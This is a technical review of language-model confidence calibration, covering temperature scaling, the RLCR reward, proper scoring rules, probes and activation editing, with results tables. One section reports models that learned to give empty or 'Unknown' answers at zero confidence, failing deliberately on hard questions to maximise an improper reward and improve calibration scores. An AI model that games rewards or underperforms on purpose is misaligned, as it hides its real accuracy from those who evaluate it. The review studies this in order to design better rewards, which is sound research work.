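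With its original confidences, the example model acts on the 80 answers at 90% without having them checked. Of these, 28 are wrong, which costs $280, and checking the other 20 answers costs $40. After temperature scaling, the confidence for both groups falls below 80%, so all 100 answers are checked, which costs $200. The total drops from $320 to $200, although the new confidences separate right answers from wrong ones no better than the old ones did. A constant forecast of 60% would also reduce the total to $200.

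If a check costs $4, the threshold is 60% and the order starts to matter. With the original confidences, the system accepts everything, which costs $400. With the rescaled ones, it accepts the stronger group and checks the weaker one, which costs $360. Using a constant confidence of 60% costs at least $400.

If the rule is instead to send the least certain 10% of answers to a person, recalibration changes nothing, because those ten answers come from the weaker group both before and after scaling. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) found the same on medical exam questions. A fitted T of about 48 narrowed the range of confidences from 50–100% to 50–62%, but the error rate at each share of questions answered stayed the same.

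One objection to the cost argument is that a user with marked answers could skip calibration and find the cheapest cut-off directly. With $4 checks, a cut-off of 80% on the original confidences also gives $360. That works while the costs stay fixed, but calibrated probabilities are more useful when users face different costs or when someone has to combine the confidence with other probabilities. Mbacke and colleagues make a similar case for estimating the probability of a right answer instead of an arbitrary score.

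### Marked answers and changing data

All three corrections normally need marked answers, which can be expensive in specialist fields. Two recent methods use a model's better-calibrated base version instead.

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, explain the principle with forecasts of whether an investment will double in value. One forecaster says 10% for half of the investments and 70% for the rest, averaging 40%. Another always says 50% and is known to be calibrated. Half of the investments must therefore double, so the first forecaster is 10 points too low on average. The smallest correction raises its forecasts to 20% and 80%, which improves its Brier score by 0.01 whichever half of the investments doubles. The second forecaster always states the base rate, which is enough to correct the first one's average.

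Kong and colleagues used the base versions of three 8-billion-parameter models to correct the confidence of the instruction-tuned versions on three multiple-choice tests. They report that ECE fell by over 40% on common benchmarks.

*SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) fits a temperature by comparing a model with its base version. Matching the two can make the temperature too high and the model underconfident, because the two sometimes give different answers. An earlier method therefore dropped every question on which their answers differed. SupportCal keeps those questions but weights them by how strongly the base version and other pretrained models support the model's answer. On medical and mathematical questions, its average ECE was lower than the earlier method's in nearly all cases.

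A correction can also fail when the new questions differ from those used to fit it. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) fitted T = 0.50 on clear images, where the model was underconfident. ECE on clear images fell from 0.090 to 0.002, and the same T worked well under most kinds of image damage. But in severe low light, where the model was already far overconfident, this T raised ECE from 0.650 to 0.756.

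Some of the benefit often remains after less drastic changes. In *Re-Examining Calibration* (2022), a temperature fitted on Natural Questions also lowered ECE on three other question sets, though ECE remained higher on those sets than on Natural Questions. A model can also be well calibrated overall but less so on some topics. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.020 for a model called Jev on a set of everyday requests, but 0.077 in the worst category. Some of that difference may come from ECE's upward bias in small samples, since a category could have as few as 30 items.

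A change in the base rate alone can spoil the fit. Half of the items in Safety-Flag are harmful, but on a real platform the share might be 5%. If nothing else differs, the log-odds that any item is harmful fall by 2.94 under Bayes' rule, so a probability of 80% becomes 17%. Someone who knows the new rate can make that correction with an intercept, but not with a temperature.

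## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for stated confidence

Temperature scaling adjusts a confidence the model has already produced, whereas training changes how the model produces it. After training, the stated confidence can depend on the question, on a missing document or on a weak step in the model's reasoning. Training can therefore add resolution by separating answers that used to have the same confidence.

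Suppose a model answers questions about a set of documents, and a document it needs is missing for half of the questions. It gets 85% right when the document is present and 35% when it is missing, or 60% overall. If training rewards a low Brier score, the model does best by stating 85% confidence when the document is present and 35% when it is missing, which gives a Brier score of 0.1775.

A model that can't tell the two cases apart does best by stating the base rate. If it gives every answer the same confidence c, its expected Brier score is

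(c − b)² + b(1 − b)

which is lowest when c equals the base rate b. The same holds for any proper scoring rule. The best report is the probability of being right given whatever the model can detect, and with nothing to detect, that probability is b.

In the example, a model that initially states 95% on everything has a Brier score of 0.3625. Learning to say 60% instead lowers the score by 0.1225, and learning to notice missing documents lowers it by another 0.0625. The model can make the larger gain without any knowledge of individual answers, so the useful comparison is again with a constant forecast's Brier score, b(1 − b).

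The training signal usually comes from marking the model's answers right or wrong. Researchers have also trained models on written critiques, on biological hypotheses and on the output of probes that read a model's activations.

### The RLCR reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the model's confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed an alternative called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of what might be wrong, and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

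y − (q − y)²

At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. A wrong answer at 10% confidence loses only 0.01.

To see what this encourages, let p be the probability that a given answer is right. The expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q², which simplifies to

p² − (q − p)²

Whatever the answer, the best confidence is q = p. The expected reward is then p², so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If one candidate answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has 30%, their expected rewards are 0.36 and 0.09. The formula describes only the incentive, and a model may still fail to find any signal for estimating p.

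### RLCR against a trained classifier

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, which gave the model a visible reason for doubt. They trained another copy on 15,000 mathematical problems.

Their main baseline was a classifier. They first trained a model for correctness alone, then fine-tuned a second Qwen2.5 model to read the first model's solutions and predict whether they were right. This baseline uses two large models instead of one. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for familiar questions and the second is an average over other datasets.

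| Training data and method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness reward | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.37 / 0.46 | 0.37 / 0.46 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Same model, token probability of the answer | same | 0.36 / 0.42 | 0.36 / 0.42 | 0.72 / 0.60 |
| Same model, classifier trained on log score | same | 0.07 / 0.24 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.58 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% / 56.2% | 0.03 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.21 | 0.69 / 0.68 |
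| Mathematics, correctness reward | 72.9% / 52.5% | 0.26 / 0.49 | 0.28 / 0.49 | 0.47 / 0.52 |
| Same model, classifier trained on log score | same | 0.10 / 0.33 | 0.15 / 0.34 | 0.78 / 0.55 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% / 50.9% | 0.10 / 0.25 | 0.17 / 0.28 | 0.67 / 0.60 |
| Mathematics, RLCR after a warm-up | 72.2% / 43.8% | 0.08 / 0.18 | 0.14 / 0.24 | 0.78 / 0.66 |

The correctness reward left the HotpotQA model stating nearly 100% confidence in every answer. A model that always states 100% has a Brier score and an ECE equal to its error rate, and this model's figures match exactly. A formula applied to its stated confidence could have recovered only the base rate.

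On HotpotQA, RLCR lowered the Brier score by 0.16 compared with the correctness reward. Giving every answer the same confidence, equal to RLCR's accuracy, would score 0.235, so about five sixths of the reduction could be achieved without any information about individual answers. The rest required resolution, which by the earlier formula was at least about 0.026 for RLCR, give or take 0.005 for rounding.

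On HotpotQA, the correctness-trained model's token probabilities had a higher AUROC (0.72) than RLCR's stated confidence (0.69). The token probabilities were badly overconfident, but an order-preserving formula fitted on answers marked right or wrong could have corrected much of that. So on familiar questions, RLCR's clearest advantage is that its stated confidence needs no correction.

The evidence for better discrimination is stronger on unfamiliar questions. Across six other datasets, RLCR's AUROC averaged 0.68, compared with 0.60 for token probability and 0.58 for the classifier. AUROC was calculated separately for each dataset before averaging, so the gap can't come from telling easy datasets from hard ones. But RLCR's average ECE of 0.21 is still high, and the classifier's would have been at least as low if its average confidence had been slightly lower.

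In mathematics, RLCR and the classifier had the same ECE on familiar problems, but the classifier's AUROC was 0.78 and RLCR's was 0.67, a difference that ECE alone would miss. RLCR caught up after a warm-up in which the model learned from 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. The warm-up also lowered accuracy on unfamiliar questions, because the model often reasoned its way to the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. An extra line in the prompt raised accuracy from 43.8% to 49.8%, and AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.62. Some of the model's apparent discrimination may therefore have come from giving low confidence to these answer-field errors.

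RLCR had mixed results with two other models on familiar questions. With OLMo 2 7B, it lowered ECE on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09, but the model's Brier score of 0.24 was no better than a constant forecast's. With Qwen3 8B, the Brier score was 0.28, worse than a constant forecast's 0.24. On unfamiliar questions, AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.65 for OLMo and from 0.62 to 0.71 for Qwen.

Damani and colleagues also tested how much the written analysis contributes. With the analysis, the RLCR model's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21. Without it, the score was 0.23, close to that of a constant forecast. Asking the correctness-trained model for the same analysis lowered its Brier score only from 0.37 to 0.35. So prompting for the analysis helped little without the reward, and training with the reward alone mostly improved calibration.

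The RLCR confidences also help choose among several sampled answers to the same question. Weighting each answer's vote by its confidence gave higher accuracy than a plain majority vote. If the confidences had all been equal, the two votes would have given identical results.

### When a wrong answer earns the most

Earlier methods based the reward only on the Brier score. If a model truthfully states its probability p of being right, its expected reward is −p(1 − p). An honest attempt with a 60% chance of being right receives −0.24 on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, stated with 0% confidence, receives 0, the highest possible reward.

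When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Its accuracy, ECE and Brier score were all zero. They avoided the collapse by applying the reward to the analysis and confidence but not to the answer. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53 and the Brier score was 0.24, the same as a constant forecast would get. These are the scores to expect from a model that found almost no usable signal and learned the base rate. Damani and colleagues suggest that the starting model, already trained for correctness, may have varied its output too little to learn from.

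*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* works out which rewards avoid the collapse. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer at confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. The paper sets three requirements:

- **Interpretability:** f rises with confidence and g falls.
- **Proper scoring:** the expected reward, p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c), is highest at c = p. Its slope must be zero there, so p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0.
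- **Best effort:** with truthful confidence, the expected reward p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p) rises with p, so a better answer always earns more.

The slope of the best-effort expression is f(p) − g(p) + p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p). Proper scoring makes the last two terms cancel, which leaves f(p) − g(p). To keep the slope from being negative, a right answer must never earn less than a wrong one at the same confidence. Since f rises and g falls with confidence, this only needs checking at the lowest confidence the model can state.

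The Brier score alone fails this check, because at 0% confidence a right answer scores −1 and a wrong one scores 0. RLCR adds 1 for a right answer, which brings both scores to 0, so it just passes. It would fail if the Brier penalty were doubled. Unless the designer limits how low confidence can go, the logarithmic score fails at any weight, because a right answer at 0% confidence receives an infinite penalty.

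The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model after training with different rewards. The first three columns of results are for a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed, and the last is for medium-difficulty math problems from DeepMath.

| Reward | Passes? | Easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Yes | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 39.4% |
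| Brier score only | No | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score (RLCR) | Yes | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 38.0% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier score | No | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | No | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, the expected reward for an honest attempt is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%. Training should therefore favor deliberate errors on hard questions and honest attempts on easy ones. The results fit this prediction. Accuracy was lower than under the correctness reward, by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. Some responses read "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. On BigMath, an easier set of problems, the same reward hardly lowered accuracy.

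Such selective failure is hard to spot because it can improve measures of confidence while accuracy falls. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 30% chance on the rest, and states those probabilities as its confidence. Its accuracy is 55%, its ECE is zero, its Brier score is 0.185 and its AUROC is 0.75. If it instead answers "Unknown" with 0% confidence on the harder half, ECE stays at zero, the Brier score improves to 0.08 and AUROC rises to 0.92. Accuracy falls to 40%, but a study that left out accuracy would show only the improvements.

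The three requirements remove the incentive to fail on purpose, but they don't guarantee that a model will learn well. A reward that mixes features of the Brier and logarithmic scores meets all three, yet it left accuracy on the medium DeepMath problems at 22.6%.

The paper also connects these rewards to a quiz proposed by Kalai and colleagues. For a given threshold t, a right answer scores 1 point, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above t. Stating a confidence c is like answering every version of the quiz with t below c and abstaining from the others. Adding up the scores over all thresholds, each weighted by 2(1 − t), gives 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward.

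### Five question sets before and after training

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to state its confidence, p. The paper describes the reward in two ways. In the main text, the reward is p for a right answer and −p for a wrong one, which is improper, like the symmetric rule that Fang and colleagues tried. In the proofs and the comparison of reward designs, it is 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one, which is proper and the same as RLCR's. The trained model often stated middling confidences, which is consistent with the proper version.

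Besides ECE, Guo and colleagues report a measure called AUSC, which they don't define. AUSC normally means the area under the selective accuracy curve. To compute it, we rank the answers by confidence, find the accuracy of the most confident 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%, and average the results. If confidence carries no information, every share has the same expected accuracy, so the expected area equals the overall accuracy, b. If the ranking is perfect, accuracy stays at 100% until all the correct answers are included and then falls gradually to b, which gives an area of b(1 − ln b). The reported figures fit this definition. For example, on MuSiQue before training, AUSC was 0.126 and accuracy was 12.1%.

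Because the measure rises with accuracy, the last column of the table shows how far it got from b towards the perfect ranking.

| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE | AUSC | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 35.7% → 35.6% | 0.459 → 0.085 | 0.477 → 0.536 | 33% → 49% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 22.4% → 28.0% | 0.407 → 0.164 | 0.267 → 0.458 | 13% → 50% |
| MuSiQue | 12.1% → 14.4% | 0.543 → 0.089 | 0.126 → 0.224 | 2% → 29% |
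| Natural Questions | 46.5% → 48.2% | 0.367 → 0.033 | 0.560 → 0.625 | 27% → 41% |
| TriviaQA | 63.9% → 68.4% | 0.242 → 0.211 | 0.749 → 0.838 | 38% → 59% |

On HotpotQA, accuracy stayed flat, so the 0.059 rise in selective accuracy must come from a better ranking of answers by confidence. That gain is modest compared with the fall in ECE, most of which came from lower confidence overall. After training, confidence averaged 29% on wrong answers and only 53% on right ones. Before training, it had averaged about 93% on right answers across all datasets.

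On 2WikiMultihopQA, selective accuracy rose by 0.191, of which 0.056 came from higher accuracy and 0.135 from better ranking. This is much stronger evidence that the model learned to separate right answers from wrong ones, even though ECE fell less than on HotpotQA.

On TriviaQA, ECE barely changed because training had turned overconfidence into underconfidence. The trained model's average confidence was about 48%, while 68% of its answers were right. ECE therefore hid an improvement: the model's confidence got better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, by more than on HotpotQA. A simple upward correction could remove most of the remaining calibration error.

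The ECEs reported from before training are unreliable. On MuSiQue, the base model's wrong answers had an average confidence of 81%. Even with 0% confidence in every right answer, its average confidence would have exceeded its accuracy by 59 points, so its ECE could not have been 0.543, as reported. The study marks answers by both exact match and partial overlap, and mixing the two might explain the discrepancy. The true starting ECE was probably higher, which would make the fall in ECE larger but wouldn't affect the trained model's figures.

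Two other results support a gain in discrimination. In a test of 500 questions, training raised the correlation between stated confidence and the success rate over repeated attempts from 0.18 to 0.52. In the study's overall evaluation, the trained model's Brier score was 0.166, against 0.230 for always stating its average accuracy, so its resolution was at least 0.066. If that evaluation mixed the five datasets equally, differences in their difficulty could account for up to about 0.034 of that resolution.

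Guo and colleagues report an ECE of 0.036 for their method. Simpler corrections did worse, with an ECE of 0.185 for a single fitted temperature, 0.166 for a separate temperature for each question, and 0.204 and 0.226 for two kinds of supervised fine-tuning. Temperature scaling is a weak test here, because the base model answered at most 37% of questions correctly but usually stated a confidence far above 50%. Platt scaling would have been a fairer comparison.

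The training seems to have changed the model's internal computation very little. At the position where the model writes its confidence, the geometry of its activations was almost identical before and after training, and the output changed mainly in the confidence digit. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model already had the information and learned to report it.

They also trained a version that writes a marker word in the middle of its reasoning when it is unsure of a fact. Averaged over six datasets, accuracy rose from 28% to 59% on responses without the marker and from 1% to 15% on responses with it. If we treat the marker as a two-level confidence score, resolution rose from about 0.016 to 0.042, but AUROC rose only from 0.71 to 0.73. Some of the accuracy gain came from formatting, since only 59% of responses had a complete answer line before training and nearly all did afterwards.

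### Training the probability of the answer token

Stated confidence is easy to vary, because a model can write 60% in one attempt and 90% in the next. The token probability of a final choice gives training much less variation to learn from. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues studied this probability in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, work done at Amazon Web Services using three Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions and content moderation.

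They compared supervised fine-tuning on the right option with reinforcement learning for correctness. Averaged over the three models and four datasets, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 80.1% | 0.182 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.2% | 0.063 |
| Reinforcement learning for correctness | 86.0% | 0.133 |

Reinforcement learning lowered ECE by 4.9 points and raised accuracy by 5.9, so the higher accuracy explains the whole improvement. Yaldiz and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the distribution of confidences, which stayed close to 100%. Supervised fine-tuning, which minimises the logarithmic score as pretraining does, lowered confidence. The reinforcement-learning models also reasoned before choosing, while the supervised ones learned to choose directly, so the choice of reward was not the only thing that affected calibration.

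To find out why reinforcement learning left the models so confident, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each training question from the original models. Depending on the model and dataset, between 94.6% and 99.9% of the responses gave the final option a probability above 99%, because the reasoning had already determined the choice before the model wrote it. Reinforcement learning makes better-rewarded responses more likely, but there were almost no moderately confident responses for it to reinforce.

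A calibration-aware version of reinforcement learning adjusts the probability of the final option directly during training. It kept the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning and lowered ECE by up to 9 points. The lower ECE alone doesn't show whether the confidences got better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. The smallest model's confidences covered a broader range after this training, so they didn't collapse to a single value, but lowering an overconfident model's log-odds by a fixed formula would also spread them out.

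### Do calibrated confidences fit together?

A model can be calibrated over a whole test set and still give inconsistent confidence on related questions. For example, "Where was the founder of the National Women's Party born?" and "Where was Alice Paul born?" have the same answer, because Alice Paul was the founder. The second question requires one step fewer, so a model with consistent probabilities should be at least as confident on it.

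Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested this on pairs of such questions from MuSiQue, mostly with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model. When they measured confidence by agreement among 16 samples, the model was less confident on the easier question in 31% of cases. With stated confidence, the figure was 4.9%, but that was because the model stated nearly 100% confidence in almost everything. Its stated confidences in competing answers to the same question added up to far more than 100%, missing the correct total by 506 percentage points on average.

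Agreement, which exposed the most contradictions, was also best at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.825, compared with 0.559 for stated confidence, and its calibration error was about a third as large.

The 31% figure probably includes some noise. If the model's true agreement were 70% on both questions, the estimates from 16 samples would differ by chance, and the harder question would show higher agreement about two times in five. Matta and colleagues acknowledge a different ambiguity, that agreement among samples may not reflect what the model believes.

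They then compared models and settings that differ in training and inference. Changes that lowered calibration error left the contradictions as common as before. Step-by-step reasoning and training on human preferences both improved calibration and discrimination but did not make the probabilities consistent. A strictly increasing formula cannot remove the contradictions, because the harder question keeps the higher confidence.

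Training against a proper score can do somewhat better. Damani and colleagues added up the RLCR model's confidences in different answers to the same question, only one of which could be right. On HotpotQA, the totals clustered around 100%. On unfamiliar questions, they often exceeded 100%, but were closer to it than the totals from the model trained only for correctness.

A more direct approach is to penalise the contradictions. In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta, Naphade and Zou use the idea of a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Suppose a model gives 70% to one answer and 60% to another that can't also be right. Someone could sell it two bets, each paying $1 if its answer is right, for 70 cents and 60 cents. The seller would collect $1.30 and pay out at most $1. Their training method penalises the model for accepting such sets of bets. It produced more consistent probabilities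 than fine-tuning on the Brier score, on both familiar and unfamiliar questions.

Consistency is a separate goal from discrimination. A model that gives 50% to every yes-or-no claim and 50% to its opposite can't lose to a Dutch book on those pairs, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish true claims from false ones. Conversely, *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that methods with good calibration or discrimination often gave different confidences when the researchers reworded the prompt, or the same confidence when the meaning of the answer changed.

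## Using a model's internal signals to correct its confidence

Guo and colleagues concluded that their model already had information about its errors, and that training taught it to report that information. Researchers can also look for such information directly in a model's activations, the numbers the model computes at each layer for each token. They usually use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from the activations whether the model's answer is right.

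To fit a probe, a researcher has the model answer several thousand questions, marks the answers, and records the activations at one layer and one token, such as the last token before the answer. Logistic regression then finds a weight for each activation:

probability of a right answer = σ(w · h + c)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, c is a constant, and σ turns log-odds into a probability. The researcher tests the probe on new questions.

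Logistic regression minimises the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, so a probe trained this way is usually well calibrated, with low ECE, on questions like those it learned from. Higher resolution than stated confidence is more interesting, because it means the model's internal signals contain information about its answers that its stated confidence leaves out. The three-signal audit found such a gap, and *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes beat stated confidence in all three domains it tested.

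### Is the information only in the activations?

Unlike the model's stated confidence, a probe is trained on answers marked right or wrong. *Not One Belief* (2026) warns that a probe can learn the task itself instead of revealing what the activations encode. For example, it might learn which topics are hard, something a classifier could also learn from the text of the questions.

A fairer test gives the same answers, marked right or wrong, to a classifier that can't see the activations. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built one from the question, the answer's text and format, the token probabilities and the agreement among samples. Adding a probe's score raised AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B by 0.039 on multiple-choice cybersecurity questions, with a 95% interval of 0.026 to 0.052. On a task of recalling the codes of known attack techniques and software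 weaknesses, the gain was only 0.004, partly because the classifier was already close to perfect. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations improved the prediction of correctness over features of the prompt by at most about 3 percentage points, which was within the noise.

But simple text features are not always enough. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a classifier that used only words and text lengths did little better than chance at predicting whether a model would change its answer (AUROC 0.56) or whether its second answer would be right (AUROC 0.59).

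A probe can therefore reveal information missing from the stated confidence, even if much of it is also available from token probabilities or repeated samples.

### Training a model to state the probe's estimate

Xi and colleagues fitted probes to two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, using 10,000 questions from TriviaQA. They tested the probes on other TriviaQA questions and on three new datasets. They then trained each model to state its probe's estimate, in four steps:

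1. The model answered each of 15,000 TriviaQA questions 20 times, and the probe scored every response.
2. The researchers replaced the confidence in each response with a probe score, including any figure mentioned in the reasoning. In one response, the model named York as the first British European City of Culture, with 85% confidence. The right answer was Glasgow, and the new figure was 66%.
3. A second model rejected responses whose wording no longer fitted the new figure.
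4. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of the model on 10,000 of the remaining responses.

In the version they recommend, every response to a question gets the average probe score for that question.

The table shows the Brier components for the original stated confidence and for the probe. Xi and colleagues don't report resolution for the retrained models, so the last column gives the approximate minimum resolution implied by accuracy, ECE and Brier score.

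| Model and questions | Reliability error, stated → probe | Resolution, stated | Resolution, probe | Resolution after retraining, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.052 → 0.001 | 0.059 | 0.116 | 0.099 |
| Qwen, EntityQuestions (new) | 0.297 → 0.000 | 0.040 | 0.098 | 0.088 |
| Qwen, NQ-open (new) | 0.207 → 0.009 | 0.023 | 0.077 | 0.064 |
| Qwen, SimpleQA (new) | 0.480 → 0.019 | 0.001 | 0.004 | – |
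| Ministral, TriviaQA | 0.068 → 0.000 | 0.018 | 0.112 | 0.095 |
| Ministral, EntityQuestions (new) | 0.413 → 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.075 | 0.064 |
| Ministral, NQ-open (new) | 0.268 → 0.021 | 0.013 | 0.066 | 0.059 |
| Ministral, SimpleQA (new) | 0.612 → 0.058 | 0.000 | 0.001 | – |

Except on SimpleQA, the retrained models kept at least about five sixths of the probe's resolution, including on two datasets not used in training. Their resolution was also well above that of the original stated confidence, so retraining did much more than compress the confidences.

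SimpleQA is the exception because the models got only about 7% of its questions right and even the probe had almost no resolution. The retrained Qwen model had a Brier score of 0.101 there, worse than the 0.071 it would have had by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence.

### Labels, probe or retraining?

Several comparisons for Qwen help separate the effects of the marked answers, the probe and the retraining. Each cell gives ECE, AUROC and Brier score in that order, and the last column gives averages across the three new datasets.

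| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | New datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Original stated confidence | 0.178 / 0.825 / 0.184 | 0.542 / 0.715 / 0.468 |
| The same after isotonic regression | 0.013 / 0.825 / 0.128 | 0.274 / 0.714 / 0.236 |
| Classifier without activations | 0.042 / 0.858 / 0.128 | 0.332 / 0.697 / 0.285 |
| Model trained to state success rates | 0.093 / 0.878 / 0.119 | 0.227 / 0.747 / 0.220 |
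| ConfTuner | 0.048 / 0.913 / 0.100 | 0.125 / 0.815 / 0.136 |
| Model trained to state probe averages | 0.012 / 0.930 / 0.090 | 0.099 / 0.785 / 0.141 |
| Probe alone | 0.014 / 0.948 / 0.080 | 0.062 / 0.795 / 0.126 |

On TriviaQA, isotonic regression had almost the same ECE as training on probe averages but a much worse Brier score. The trained model therefore beats an order-preserving correction of the original confidence, which is the third of the four checks.

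Neither the marked answers nor the retraining alone explains the result. The classifier without activations also learned from marked answers, using response length, stated confidence, signs of hesitation and token probability, but its AUROC on the new datasets was lower than that of the original stated confidence. Fine-tuning the model without changing the confidences left ECE on the new datasets at 0.522.

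In the fourth row, the model learned to state how often it had answered each training question correctly. These success rates were better estimates of its accuracy than the probe's scores, yet training on them produced a worse model. Xi and colleagues suggest that the model can learn to reproduce the probe's scores on new questions because those scores reflect only what the activations encode. Success rates, in their view, also vary for reasons that the activations don't encode, and the model can only memorise that variation. To test this, they gave the success-rate labels the probe's range of values but kept their order, which left ECE on new datasets at 0.233. Giving the labels the probe's order but keeping their original range lowered it to 0.145. This supports their explanation but does not prove it.

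A probe isn't necessary for raising resolution. ConfTuner trains the final stated confidence directly on marked answers, using a version of the Brier score, and it had the best AUROC of all on the new datasets. Its weakness was inconsistency. When the reasoning also mentioned a confidence, the final figure differed from it by more than 20 points in 28% of responses, compared with 0.1% for a model trained on probe scores. The ConfTuner result comes from a single training run.

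The probe alone did slightly better than the model trained to imitate it. Retraining is still useful in practice because people who see only a model's text can't run a probe.

### What the probe misses

Most of the probe's AUROC comes from recognising which questions the model can answer. When Xi and colleagues compared only right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe for Qwen had an AUROC of 0.650, about the same as agreement among samples (0.637). Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was therefore about as accurate as taking a majority vote. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found, by contrast, that activations from early in the reasoning could separate two answers to the same question, even though they added little across questions once the baseline included question difficulty.

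The probe also misses mistakes that the model makes consistently. Xi and colleagues repeated their experiment on multiple-choice questions, asking each test question with the options in four different orders. On questions where Qwen usually chose the same wrong option in every order, the probe's average confidence was 67%, and the retrained model's was 70%. Both were less overconfident than the original model, which stated 89%, but on average they still rated the wrong answers as more likely right than wrong.

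On a very different task, a probe can still rank answers well but lose its calibration. Qwen got 94% of a set of mathematical problems right. On those problems, the TriviaQA probe had a higher AUROC than stated confidence (0.864 compared with 0.638) but a much worse ECE (0.398 compared with 0.045).

### Editing activations under a probe's guidance

Researchers can change a model's activations while it states its confidence, without retraining it. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) averaged the difference between activations that led to high and low stated confidence. Adding multiples of this difference moved Llama's average confidence on one exam from 19% to 88%. Their full method uses a probe to estimate accuracy on each question, then adjusts the stated confidence to match. They report that this improved calibration by a factor of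 four to seven.

They also found that the direction for stated confidence was nearly perpendicular to the probe's direction for accuracy. This is weak evidence that the model represents the two separately, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular too. A more informative result is that the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were partly opposed when the model solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same response, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63.

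Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, used a probe to decide whether to intervene. Their models solved mathematical problems and then answered "yes" or "no" when asked if they were confident. The researchers measured confidence as the probability of "yes" relative to "no". The Qwen model answered "yes" 97.5% of the time.

The probe learned to tell wrong "yes" answers from right ones. If it gave at least a 50% chance that a response was wrong, the method rescaled the outputs of attention heads in the next four layers. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information between tokens. Each output z became

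z′ = (1 + (g − 1)s)z

where s is the probe's score and g is a learned factor for that head. With a score below 50%, nothing changed. The edit came after the model had written its answer, so accuracy stayed the same.

| Model and method | ECE | AUROC | Wrong answers switched to "no" | Right answers switched to "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no edit | 0.219 | 0.665 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B, uniform shift | 0.219 | 0.667 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
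| Qwen3-4B, guided by probe | 0.117 | 0.903 | 82.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemma3-4B, no edit | 0.263 | 0.768 | – | – |
| Gemma3-4B, uniform shift | 0.262 | 0.768 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma3-4B, guided by probe | 0.169 | 0.817 | 52.5% | 11.6% |

*The last two columns count only answers for which the model had originally said "yes".*

The rise in Qwen's AUROC is far too large to come from compression. Suppose that three quarters of its "yes" answers were right, a rough estimate from the original ECE. Of every 1,000 such answers, the edit would leave about 714 at "yes", with 94% of them right, and switch about 286 to "no", with 28% right. If we treat "yes" and "no" as two levels of confidence, resolution would rise from zero to about 0.088.

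The uniform shift is a weak control because it changed almost nothing, so its result does not rule out other methods that work without a probe. A uniform shift in the final log-odds could have lowered ECE considerably, but it would have left AUROC unchanged.

The gain also depends heavily on marked answers. Li and colleagues used 5,000 training problems to fit the probe and learn the scaling factors, but did not use them to adjust the unedited model. The test problems came from the same dataset, so the results don't show whether the gain carries over to new kinds of question.

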